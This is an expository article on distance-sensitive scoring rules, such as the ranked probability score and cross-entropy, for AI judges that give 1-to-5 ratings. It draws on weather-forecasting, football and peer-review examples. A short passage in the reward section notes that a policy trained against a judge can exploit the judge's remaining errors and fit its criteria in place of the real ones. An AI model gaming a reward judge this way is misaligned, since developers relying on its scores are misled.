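# Distance-sensitive penalties for AI judges that give ordinal ratings

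## How a judge's rating distribution is penalised

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have one language model, called a judge or grader, rate another model's answers, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. Similarly, developers train a reward model to score answers, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce answers that score higher.

A 1 to 5 scale is ordinal, meaning that its ratings have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose a human rater gives an answer a 4, one judge gives it a 5, and another gives it a 1. The first judge is much closer to the human rating. A nominal penalty ignores the order of the ratings and is the same for both judges. A distance-sensitive penalty, also called an ordinal penalty, is larger for the second judge. Weather forecasters have argued for decades over which kind is better. The argument also applies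 to AI judges, because many of them produce a probability for every rating on the scale, called a rating distribution, much as a weather forecast gives a probability of rain.

### Where the probabilities come from

In ordinary use a judge writes out its most probable rating and the rest of the distribution goes to waste, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out. Recovering it takes little work. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single digit usually makes one token. Before each token the model computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write next. With $K$ possible ratings, the evaluator takes the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ at the place where the rating belongs and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

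$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026), a method for correcting judges, reads these logits at the end of the prompt, so the judge doesn't need to write anything. The division in the softmax hides how much probability the model gave to tokens that are not ratings. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which uses a language model to rate items for a recommender system, therefore checks that the tokens "1" to "5" together hold more than 0.9 of the probability before accepting the result.

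The rating is harder to find when a judge reasons in writing first, since the reasoning may contain other digits ("Step 2", "5 charts"). The procedure in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, looks first for the string "Score:", then for a digit close to the word "score" or "rating". If it finds neither, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the output. Commercial models may also not return a probability for every rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the study gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. If the human chose a rating that is missing from the list, this assigned value makes the cross-entropy (defined below) 11.5, whatever probability the judge actually gave that rating.

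The other way to estimate the distribution is to run the judge many times and count the ratings. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied recipe for judging with GPT-4, drew 20 samples for each item because GPT-4 did not then expose its token probabilities. Twenty samples can only give estimates in steps of 0.05, and a rating whose true probability is 0.02 will be missing from about two sets of 20 in every three.

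Sampling is better motivated for reasoning judges. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that once the model has written out its reasoning, the probabilities of the ratings are sharply peaked. Most of the judge's uncertainty is about which line of reasoning it will write. Counting ratings over many lines of reasoning captures that uncertainty, but a softmax taken after only one line misses it, so the two methods can give quite different distributions for the same judge and answer. Dadkhahi and colleagues use counts, on a three-step scale for comparing two answers: first worse, tie, first better.

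### What the human label looks like

The simplest label is one person's rating. In many datasets, several people rate each answer and the label is their mean rating, which may fall between two points on the scale. Other datasets include the separate ratings, so the judge's distribution can be compared with the distribution of human ratings.

A mean hides how much raters disagree. Four raters who give 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a mean of 4, and so do four who give 1, 5, 5 and 5. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats each such reduction as an explicit function, with one for the human ratings and another for the judge's, and both have to be chosen. The lost information matters because raters often disagree. Lyu and colleagues cite SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, where the experts' first-round agreement was 0.413 on Krippendorff's alpha, on which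 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Five penalties, two judges

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the judge assigns to rating $k$, let $y$ be the human rating, and let $F_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the human label is 4. Judge A gives the five ratings probabilities of (.05, .05, .10, .40, .40). Judge B gives (.40, .05, .10, .40, .05), which is A's distribution with the first and last entries swapped. Lower is better for every penalty in the table.

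| Penalty | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Brier score | $\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \mathbf{1}[y = k])^2$ | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Ranked probability score (RPS) | $\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k])^2$ | 0.2125 | 0.6675 |
| Expected absolute error | $\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \lvert k - y \rvert$ | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Squared error of the expected score | $\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k - y\right)^2$ | 0.0025 | 1.8225 |

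Cross-entropy and the Brier score give both judges the same penalty. The other three give them different penalties because A puts most of its misplaced probability on 5, next to the human's rating, while B puts most of it on 1. The last row is calculated from the expected score, the probability-weighted mean of the ratings, which is 4.05 for A and 2.65 for B.

The RPS, which E. S. Epstein proposed in 1969, looks the least familiar of the five, but it is the Brier score in another guise. Cut the scale at some rating $k$ and ask a yes-or-no question: is the human rating $k$ or lower? The judge's probability of a yes is $F_k$. The squared gap between that probability and the true answer is a Brier score for a yes-or-no event, and the RPS adds up these scores over all the cut-offs. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it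 in just this way, as the Brier score on cumulative probabilities. Here is the sum for the two judges:

| Is the rating… | True answer | A's probability | A's penalty | B's probability | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower? | no | .05 | .0025 | .40 | .1600 |
| 2 or lower? | no | .10 | .0100 | .45 | .2025 |
| 3 or lower? | no | .20 | .0400 | .55 | .3025 |
| 4 or lower? | yes | .60 | .1600 | .95 | .0025 |
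| Total | | | .2125 | | .6675 |

If the correct rating is 4, probability on a rating of 1 counts against the judge at three cut-offs, and probability on a rating of 5 at only one. The RPS penalises more distant ratings more heavily only because they count at more cut-offs. It gives every cut-off the same weight, which assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. An evaluator who doubts this can weight the cut-offs differently, an option mentioned in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to scoringrules, a software library for forecasters.

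Published RPS values are not always directly comparable because they use different scales. According to the documentation for scoringutils, another software package, its *rps_ordinal* score ranges from 0 to one less than the number of categories, as in the table. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023), a paper on grading medical images, divides by $K-1$ so that the worst score is 1. On that scale, A scores 0.053 and B scores 0.167.

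Expected absolute error is also the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between the judge's distribution and the single label $y$. This distance is the least total movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into another. Finding it usually requires optimisation, but *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) proves that this is unnecessary with a single label, because all the probability has to move to $y$. The total is then the sum of each $p_k$ times the distance from $k$ to $y$, which is the formula in the table. Adding the absolute gaps between the two cumulative distributions gives the same number, as *Deep Ordinal Regression using Optimal Transport Loss and Unimodal Output Probabilities* (2020) notes. For A, the gaps are .05, .10, .20 and .40, which sum to 0.75. The RPS squares these gaps before adding them. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses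 the unsquared sum to measure how far a prediction lies from one annotator's rating at a time.

With several votes, the Wasserstein distance no longer equals the expected absolute error. If four raters gave 3, 4, 4 and 5, a judge that exactly reproduced the share of votes at each rating would be at Wasserstein distance 0 from them, but its expected absolute error, averaged over the four votes, would be 0.75.

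"Squared error" is similarly ambiguous. The version in the table squares the gap between the mean rating and the label. *Deep Ordinal Regression* also allows a penalty that squares each rating's distance from the label and then averages the squares, which gives 1.15 for A and 3.95 for B. This exceeds the first version by the variance of the judge's distribution. If the label is 4, a judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 receives no penalty under the first version, even though it gave the correct rating no probability.

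A further identity ties the RPS to expected absolute error. It is best known for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the version of the RPS for numbers on a continuous scale, but it holds for ratings as well:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \mathbb{E}\lvert X - y \rvert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lvert X - X' \rvert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the judge's distribution and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The first term is the expected absolute error. The second is half of the distribution's spread, which the score subtracts. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which scores economic models with the CRPS, explains that this subtraction makes the score penalise spread only where the outcomes are less spread out than the distribution. For A the result is 0.75 − 0.5375 = 0.2125, and for B it is 1.45 − 0.7825 = 0.6675. A judge that puts all its probability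 on one rating has no spread to subtract, so its RPS is the number of steps by which it missed.

The RPS also handles separate votes without trouble. Lyu and colleagues score the judge against each rater's vote and average the results within an item, so that an item with many raters counts no more than an item with few. Some algebra shows what this average contains. Let $G_k$ be the share of raters who chose $k$ or lower. Then the average RPS over the votes equals

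$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - G_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} G_k (1 - G_k)$$

Only the first sum depends on the judge, so training on single votes pulls the judge towards the raters' shares. The second sum measures the raters' disagreement, which no judge can reduce. With votes of 3, 4, 4 and 5, judge A's average is 0.4125, of which 0.375 comes from this disagreement. A judge's raw RPS therefore looks worse on a contentious dataset than on an easy one, even if the judge did equally well on both.

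### Proper, local, distance-sensitive

Statisticians call a penalty of this kind a scoring rule, and they sort scoring rules by a few properties. A rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no lower penalty from any other report than from an honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a higher expected penalty. In symbols, with $\mathbb{Q}$ for what the forecaster really believes and $\mathbb{P}$ for any report, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as

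$$S(\mathbb{Q}, \mathbb{Q}) \le S(\mathbb{P}, \mathbb{Q})$$

where $S(\mathbb{P}, \mathbb{Q})$ is the average penalty for reporting $\mathbb{P}$ when outcomes follow $\mathbb{Q}$. Strictly proper rules allow equality only when $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ are the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the classic reason for wanting this, which is that it encourages forecasters to be careful and honest.

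When training a judge, it is most useful to interpret $\mathbb{Q}$ as the true frequencies of human ratings for a given answer. Strict propriety then means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the distribution that matches those frequencies has the lowest penalty.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) explains that cross-entropy, the Brier score and the RPS are all strictly proper. The squared error of the expected score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the mean of the judge's distribution. Expected absolute error is not proper, because it rewards a judge for putting all its probability on its median rating. Galdran correctly concludes that the Brier score is proper, but infers this from the score never being negative and falling to zero when the forecast matches the label. The same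 reasoning would wrongly classify expected absolute error as proper.

A local rule depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Cross-entropy, known in forecasting as the logarithmic score, is local, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) identifies it as the only strictly proper rule that is. A distance-sensitive rule penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the outcome. The scoringrules guide notes that people often call any rule that is not local "distance-sensitive". Galdran's narrower usage is more helpful for ratings, because the Brier score is neither local nor sensitive to distance. It depends on the probabilities of the wrong ratings, but not on where those ratings sit on the scale.

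The Brier score rewards an even spread over the wrong ratings. A third judge, C, also gives the correct rating .40 but puts .15 on each of the other four. Its cross-entropy is also 0.916. Its Brier score is 0.45, better than A's 0.535, but its RPS is 0.3375, worse than A's 0.2125. So two strictly proper rules rank A and C in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data will not settle such cases, because strictly proper rules all put the perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently however long the record. Whether distance should count is still disputed. Galdran calls it essential for ordered grades, while *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near a forecast's median however little probability the forecast put there.

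### Common measures of agreement

Papers on judges also report a few simpler measures, most of which need a single number from the judge instead of a distribution.

- Exact match is the share of answers on which the judge's rating equals the human one.
- Mean absolute error is the average number of steps between the judge's rating and the human one.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to the human scores, so a judge that is always exactly one point too low still gets a perfect 1.
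- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores, and responds only to whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do.
- Jensen-Shannon distance compares two whole distributions and ignores the order of the categories; A and B both lie 0.524 from a label of 4, where the maximum is 0.833.

Exact match depends on how the evaluator picks one rating from the distribution. Ratings 4 and 5 tie as judge A's most probable, and ratings 1 and 4 tie as judge B's, so a coin toss decides whether each judge matches. If the toss picks 5 for A and 1 for B, both fail exact match equally, but the absolute error is one step for A and three for B.

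The two correlations are meaningful only over many answers, and they can be high even when a judge's ratings are consistently too generous. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 only as a first hurdle, then checks agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

### Training, evaluation and reward

A penalty can act in three places, and a choice that suits one of them may not suit the others.

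The penalty affects training through its gradient, which determines the direction and strength of the push on each logit. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on a wrong rating's logit is that rating's probability, so judge A's 5 and judge B's 1 each get a downward push of 0.40. Under the RPS, the push is 0.15 on A's 5 and about 0.59 on B's 1. A distance-sensitive penalty thus pushes down the far mistake much more strongly than the near one.

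Judges are evaluated on answers held out from training, and developers often switch measures at this point because the evaluation measure doesn't have to be differentiable. Dadkhahi and colleagues use the RPS to fit the model that combines their judge's votes, then evaluate it with mean absolute error. They don't fit it with mean absolute error because that changes only when a predicted rating changes, so it provides no useful gradient. Both measures take the order of the ratings into account. Lyu and colleagues also train on the RPS for ordinal scales, but their main evaluation measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which penalises a near miss as much as a distant one. They also report the RPS, Spearman correlation and mean absolute error. Results can also depend on how the score is derived from the judge's output. In *JudgeMoE*, a method for combining several judges, Liu, James and colleagues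 (2026) found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better than the single rating a judge writes out.

The third place is the reward. When a policy trains against a judge, there is normally no human rating for the new answer, so no penalty can be computed. The policy learns to raise the judge's score, which is often the expected score. Distance still counts through the numbers attached to the ratings. Shifting .10 of the judge's probability from 1 to 5 raises the expected score by 0.40, while shifting it from 4 to 5 raises it by 0.10. But the penalty was applied earlier, when the judge was trained or chosen, and the policy can now exploit any error left in the judge. Liu and colleagues raised this worry about *G-Eval* in 2023. Their GPT-4 judge gave higher average scores to summaries written by GPT-3.5 than to summaries written by people, even when human readers preferred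 the human ones. They warned that a model tuned on such scores could fit the judge's criteria instead of the real ones.

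## The forecasters' dispute over the ranked probability score

The US Weather Bureau began issuing official nationwide rain probabilities in 1965. Four years later the meteorologist Edward Epstein, who studied how useful such forecasts were to people, published the ranked probability score (RPS) in a short note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. It became a standard tool, but critics argue that a forecaster should get no credit for probability placed on outcomes that didn't happen, however close those outcomes were to the actual one.

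### Costs, losses and cut-offs

Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that Epstein derived the score from decision theory. He started from the cost/loss problem, in which a user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against bad weather or do nothing and risk a larger loss $L$. Protection is cheaper on average when the probability of bad weather is above $C/L$. Epstein extended the problem from two kinds of weather to any number of ordered categories.

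Decisions of this kind lead to squared gaps when users' costs are spread evenly. Suppose the costs range from 0 to 1, $L = 1$, and the forecast gives bad weather a probability of $p$. If the bad weather comes, users with costs above $p$ are unprotected, and their extra loss compared with perfect foresight averages $(1-p)^2/2$ over all users. If the weather stays fine, users with costs below $p$ have paid for protection they didn't need, and their extra loss averages $p^2/2$ over all users. Either way, the average extra loss is half the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Adding this up over every cut-off on the scale gives half the RPS.

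The RPS therefore measures the loss that a forecast causes across a population of users who act at different cut-offs. Developers who use a judge's ratings also act at different cut-offs. One may keep only answers rated 4 or higher, while another also keeps those rated 3.

*Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) reproduces Epstein's original formula, which looks quite different from the modern one and runs from 0 for the worst forecast to 1 for the best. It simplifies to $1 - \mathrm{RPS}/(K-1)$, so the two always rank forecasts the same way. Allan Murphy, Epstein's doctoral student, introduced the simpler sum of squares. In 1970 Murphy compared the RPS with the Brier score and recommended using the RPS, at least alongside the Brier score, when the categories have an order. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014)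 explains that the RPS gained importance with ensemble forecasting, which runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting points to produce probabilities for almost any variable in the model.

### When one forecast is more distant than another

Also in 1970, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein gave "distance" a formal meaning, which Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, restate. Take two different forecasts with cumulative probabilities $F_k$ and $F'_k$, and let the outcome be $y$. The forecast with $F'$ is more distant from $y$ if

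$$F'_k \ge F_k \ \text{ for } k < y, \qquad F'_k \le F_k \ \text{ for } k \ge y$$

One forecast is more distant than another if it can be turned into the other purely by moving probability towards the outcome. A rule is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always gets the worse score. The RPS is sensitive to distance because a perfect forecast has a cumulative probability of 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome on, and the more distant forecast is at least as far from those values as the other forecast at every cut-off.

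*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which wind power output is divided into five bands and band 3 occurs. Two of the forecasters gave band 3 a probability of .60, but one put .20 on each of bands 2 and 4, and the other put .20 on each of bands 1 and 5. Both get the same Brier score, but the RPS is 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second, whose remaining probability was farther from band 3.

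However, the definition leaves many pairs of forecasts unranked, including those of judges A and B from the previous section. When the label was 4, B put much more probability than A on a rating of 1 but less on 5, so moving probability towards 4 cannot turn B's forecast into A's. The RPS still ranks them because it adds up gains and losses at different cut-offs. That ranking comes from squaring the gaps and weighting the cut-offs equally, and sensitivity to distance in the formal sense doesn't justify it.

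The RPS is one of many distance-sensitive rules. Staël von Holstein proposed a family based on it, and Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, built larger ones. They extended the power and pseudospherical families, two sets of strictly proper rules with an adjustable exponent, to take account of order while remaining strictly proper. An exponent of 2 in the original power family gives the quadratic score, which is the Brier score in another form. The extended rules can also measure a forecast against a baseline distribution. For a judge, the baseline might be how often people give each rating overall, so that a judge gains little by always predicting the most common rating. Because there are so many distance-sensitive rules, the objections to the RPS have to be sorted into those that apply to all of them and those that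 apply to the RPS alone.

### Two football simulations

The sharpest exchange was about football. In 2012 Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued that forecasters should use the RPS because match results are ordered, with a home win closer to a draw than to an away win. They made up five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and argued in each case that one forecast was better. Of the rules they tried, only the RPS gave the better score to the forecast they preferred in all five matches.

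Constantinou and Fenton's most contentious match ended in a home win. Forecast α gave home win, draw and away win probabilities of (.57, .33, .10), and forecast β gave (.60, .20, .20). Constantinou and Fenton preferred α, although β gave the home win a higher probability. α also has a slightly better RPS, 0.195 against 0.200. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, points out that shifting .03 of α's probability from the draw to the away win would give β the better score.

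Wheatcroft mainly objects that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the true chance of a home win is .90, a forecast of .90 is the best possible, even though a forecast of 1.00 will score better nine times out of ten. Forecasts therefore have to be compared over many matches, so Wheatcroft asked how quickly the RPS, the Brier score and the log score each identify a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

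The first simulation used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs. For each match, a coin toss decided whether α or β was the true distribution, and the program drew a result from it. A perfect forecaster always issued the true distribution, and a second forecaster always issued the wrong one. A rule succeeded if it gave the perfect forecaster the better average score after $n$ matches. The log score did best or close to best on every pair except at very small $n$. On the contentious pair, it beat the Brier score and the RPS at almost every $n$, and those two performed similarly.

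The RPS did worst on a pair in which α was (.60, .25, .15) and β was (.60, .15, .25). The log and Brier scores did about equally well on this pair, while the RPS benefited less from additional matches. Both forecasts give a home win .60, so a home win is no evidence for either, and the log and Brier scores rate them equally when it happens. But under the RPS every home win counts 0.04 in favour of α, because α put more of its remaining probability on the neighbouring draw. An away win counts 0.16 in favour of β. The perfect forecaster still comes out ahead on average, but the home wins add noise. By a normal approximation, the RPS needs about 60% more matches than the other two rules to identify the perfect forecaster with the same confidence.

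For the second simulation, Wheatcroft turned bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches into probabilities. The program took one match's probabilities as the truth, drew a result from them, and picked another match's probabilities as the imperfect forecast. The average gap between the two sets of probabilities across the three results could not exceed a limit of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. At the two tightest limits, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two looser limits, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly, but the log score still tended to do better than both.

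These results are sound, but a theorem from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, made them likely in advance. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain how the lemma relates to the log score in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. When one of two distributions is the true one, the most powerful test multiplies the probabilities each gave to the observed outcomes and compares the two products. Taking logarithms turns this comparison into a difference in total log score. In Wheatcroft's first simulation, choosing the forecaster with the better log score therefore makes the fewest possible errors, apart from ties. No distance-sensitive rule could have made fewer, whatever the order of the categories meant. The same would be true of ratings if one of two judges matched the human raters exactly.

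No judge gives exactly the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues also compared two wrong forecasts, using 100 observations at a time. The true distribution had a heavy upper tail. One forecast was a normal distribution, and the other was an equal mixture of that normal distribution and the truth, so every proper rule favours the mixture on average. A test based on the CRPS correctly chose the mixture more often than a test based on the log score. When the two distributions swapped roles, so that the normal distribution was the truth, the CRPS test had no such advantage. The log score is therefore guaranteed to identify the better forecaster faster only when one of the forecasters is right. Wheatcroft leaves the comparison of imperfect forecasters mostly to future work.

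### The case for locality

Hailiang Du, a mathematician at Durham University, argues more broadly against every rule that depends on more than the probability given to the actual outcome. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du calls a rule "implausible" if, for any ratio $r > 1$, one forecast can give the outcome $r$ times as much probability as another and still get the worse score. The CRPS and the power and pseudospherical families are all implausible. The log score is not, because the forecast that gave the outcome $r$ times as much probability always scores better by $\log r$.

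The following example has the same flaw on a small scale. The human rating is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and two judges give these distributions:

- P = (0, .35, .30, .35, 0)
- Q = (.30, 0, .40, 0, .30)

Q gave the correct rating more probability, so its log score is better, at 0.916 against 1.204. But P has the better RPS, at 0.245 against 0.36. Neither is more distant than the other in Staël von Holstein's sense, because Q has more probability both at the ends of the scale and on the correct rating. P still scores better, at 0.86 against 1.43, when a log score replaces the Brier score at each cut-off, so the squaring does not cause the reversal.

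Du's most striking objection, mentioned in the previous section, is that the CRPS gives better scores to outcomes near a forecast's median. In Du's example, which compares two forecasts with two humps each, the forecast that gave the outcome no probability can score better. A similar thing happens with ratings. A judge that reports (0, .45, .10, .45, 0) has an RPS of 0.405 if the human chooses 3 and 0.505 if the human chooses 2 or 4, so it scores best on 3 even though it gave 3 a lower probability than 2 or 4. Du adds that people overstate what Staël von Holstein proved. Staël von Holstein himself noted that his definition of sensitivity to distance was restrictive, and the RPS does not meet an alternative definition of Murphy's.

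Du also objects that the scores are hard to interpret. The difference in CRPS between two forecasters has a clear meaning only in relation to the true distribution, which weather forecasters never see. By contrast, a lead of one bit in log score (using base 2) means that one forecaster gave the outcomes, on geometric average, twice as much probability as the other did. The CRPS comparison can also depend on the units. In one of Du's examples, the forecast with the better CRPS changes at a wind speed of 11.5, but at about 11.9 if the same forecasts are expressed as wind power, which grows with the cube of speed. The conversion doesn't change how the forecasts compare on the log score.

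The RPS for ratings has no units to change, since it uses only the order of the categories, but its equal weights can affect the ranking in a similar way. If the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 had less than about 36% of the weight of the two middle steps, Q would beat P. An evaluator who has no reason to treat the steps as equal therefore has no firm reason to rank P first.

### Do the objections hold for ratings?

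Wheatcroft argues that a home win in football is little or no evidence of how likely a draw was, so it makes no sense to reward probability on the draw. That premise is weaker for ratings because, while a match has one result, an answer may have several legitimate ratings, and a single human label is just one of them. If raters usually differ by a step, a 3 from one person is evidence that others would have given a 2 or 4, and a judge that spread its probability there may have assessed the answer well. If raters split into camps, as they might over a political joke, a 3 is only weak evidence about how many others would have chosen 2 or 4.

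More ratings resolve the question about P and Q. The table gives the average penalties against one rater and against two possible groups of four raters.

| Human ratings | Log score, P | Log score, Q | RPS, P | RPS, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.204 | 0.916 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1.127 | infinite | 0.395 | 0.560 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | infinite | 1.060 | 0.895 | 0.760 |

Both rules favour P when the other raters choose 2 and 4, and Q when they choose 1 and 5. (Some scores are infinite because each judge gave some ratings no probability. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 makes the scores finite and leaves the order unchanged.) The two rules disagree only in the top row, where using the RPS amounts to assuming that the missing opinions are close to the recorded one. This assumption about people is often reasonable, and an evaluator can check it on any dataset that keeps separate ratings.

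Separate ratings also weaken Du's objection about interpretation. They provide an estimate of the distribution, which weather forecasters never see, so a difference in RPS means that one judge's cumulative probabilities are closer to the raters' than the other's. But separate ratings help the log score too. Du accepts that when the outcome itself is uncertain, probability on other values may deserve credit, and proposes averaging a local rule over that uncertainty. For ratings, that means taking the log score against every rater's vote, which rewards a judge for predicting 2 and 4 if people gave those ratings, without measuring distance. The argument for the RPS based on legitimate disagreement is therefore strongest when each answer has only one or two labels.

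When the rules still disagree despite many labels, it is because they penalise errors differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) considers forecasts that miss by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true probability of an event is .70, the Brier score rates forecasts of .60 and .80 equally, while the log score rates .60, the less confident forecast, as better. Du finds a similar split between the log score and the CRPS. When the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 gets a better log score than one with 0.5, but a worse CRPS. A developer worried about overconfident judges therefore has a reason besides locality to include the log score.

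How the ratings will be used also matters. Constantinou and Fenton defended their choice of α by imagining a gambler who bets against an away win. α gave "home win or draw" .90 and β gave it .80, so α was more useful to that gambler. Wheatcroft replies that the gambler should score the yes-or-no forecast separately, and Du likewise says that anyone who can write down the value of their decisions should use that value instead of a scoring rule. This is good advice for a developer with one fixed pass mark, but it is less helpful to someone who publishes a judge for others to use with their own pass marks, which is close to the problem Epstein set out to solve.

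### Rewarding peer reviewers

Carvalho and colleagues proposed using the RPS where there is no outcome to score against. A journal editor wants honest reviews but can never observe a manuscript's true quality, so their method scores each reviewer against the other reviewers' ratings.

The editor first converts each rating into a forecast. On a scale from 0 to 4, the editor starts with one imaginary past rating in every category and adds the reviewer's own. A reviewer who reports 0 gets the forecast (2/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which represents how that reviewer should now expect colleagues to rate the manuscript. The editor then scores the forecast against each colleague's rating with a strictly proper rule and adds up the scores. Because the rule is strictly proper, reviewers maximise their expected reward by reporting the rating they believe. The proof assumes that reviewers can't influence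 each other, try to maximise their expected reward, start with the same expectations about manuscripts, and update them by Bayes' rule.

With the Brier score and equal starting expectations, the method reduces to paying one unit for every exact match. Carvalho and colleagues consider this unfair on long scales. If a colleague gives 10 out of 10, a reviewer who said 9 earns no more than one who said 1. The RPS gives partial credit. In their example four reviewers report 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the editor adds 4 to each comparison to keep the rewards positive:

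| Reviewer's rating | Reward for exact matches | Reward under the RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.17 |

Du's complaint about the median applies even here. A reviewer who reports 0 earns 3.17 from a colleague who also reports 0, but 3.50 from one who reports 1, because the median of the forecast (2/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) is 1. The size of a payment is therefore a poor guide to how closely two reviewers agreed. Reviewers still have no reason to lie, because they can't choose their colleagues' ratings, and for any given colleague's rating the matching report earns the most.

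In experiments, Carvalho and colleagues found that reviewers rewarded through their scoring method gave more accurate reviews than those with no direct incentive for honesty. But the method can only compare opinions with other opinions. In the example, the reviewer who gave a 4 earns the least, even if the other three overlooked the manuscript's strengths.

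## Distance penalties tested on numerical prediction

Different distance-sensitive penalties can train a judge to make quite different reports. Suppose 40% of human raters would give an answer a 2 and 60% would give it a 4, and each training example records one rater's rating. The table gives the average penalty for four reports the judge might make.

| Judge's report | Expected absolute error | RPS | Squared error of the expected score | Average squared distance |
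|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 40% on 2, 60% on 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| Certain of 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Certain of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% on 3, 20% on 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.12 |

Only the RPS gives the honest report a lower expected penalty than every other report. Expected absolute error is lowest for a judge that is certain of 4, although two raters in five disagree, so it rewards false certainty. The squared error of the expected score is the same for every report with a mean of 3.2, including the honest report and the last one, so it trains the judge to match only the mean. The last column, which averages the squared distance between each rating and the vote, is lowest for a judge that is certain of 3, a rating no rater chose.

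The fault in expected absolute error is easy to prove. Let $q_j$ be the share of raters who choose $j$. Probability placed on rating $k$ then has a fixed price,

$$d_k = \sum_j q_j \lvert k - j \rvert$$

and the judge's average penalty is $\sum_k p_k d_k$. In the example the prices of the five ratings are 2.2, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8. A weighted average of fixed prices can't be lower than the lowest price, so the judge does best by putting everything on the cheapest rating, which is always a median of the votes. The honest report costs .4 × 1.2 + .6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Expected absolute error is therefore not strictly proper, and because a dishonest report costs less than the honest one, it is not proper at all. The same proof covers the last column, with squared distances as the prices.

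The RPS escapes because of the spread term it subtracts, which is 0.48 for the honest report and 0 for certainty.

Much of the experimental evidence on these differences comes from models that predict numbers, such as years, digits and running times.

### The year of a song

In an early comparison, *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) trained the same network with each of three losses. These were the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the Cramér distance, which sums the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions. When each example has one label, the KL divergence amounts to cross-entropy, the Wasserstein distance is the expected absolute error, and the Cramér distance is the ranked probability score (RPS).

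They began with a general version of the problem above. If training could compare a judge with the raters' full distribution, the honest report would be best, with a Wasserstein distance of 0. But training only has samples of votes, and a different report minimizes the average distance to a sample. With one vote per answer, the best report is certainty. With six votes per answer and a true share of 60% for the higher rating, the best report gives that rating 67%. With five votes and a true share of 90%, the best report is again 100%. More votes reduce the error for any particular split, but with any number of votes, certainty is still the best report for some divided groups of raters.

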